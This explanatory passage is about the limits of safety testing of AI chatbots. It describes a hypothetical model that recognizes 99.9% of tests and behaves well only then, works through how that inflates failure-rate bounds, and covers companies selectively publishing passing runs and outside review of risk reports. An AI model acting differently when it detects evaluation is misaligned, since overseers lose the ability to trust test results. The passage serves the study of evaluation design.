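A model may also recognize that someone is testing it. Suppose a chatbot behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 99.9% of them. Only 3,000 of three million trials then show how it normally behaves, so a clean record supports a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%, rather than below one in a million. The tester usually can't correct the figure, because the share of tests the model recognizes is unknown. Inspecting randomly chosen real conversations avoids the problem, but for dangerous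 behaviour this would mean waiting for harm to occur.

Selective reporting also weakens the bound. A chatbot with a failure rate of 3/n has about a 5% chance of passing a test of n trials. If the company secretly runs the test 14 times with new questions each time, the chatbot has about a 51% chance of passing at least once, and the company can publish only the passing result. Announcing each test in advance prevents this if someone outside the company keeps track of the announcements.

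Nobody can directly test for the most serious failures. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic instead made an argument about the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR (2026), an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument. It published its original review and an update that anticipated changes to the report. Such a review can find weak steps in the reasoning, but it doesn't bound the failure rate the way a count of failure-free trials does.
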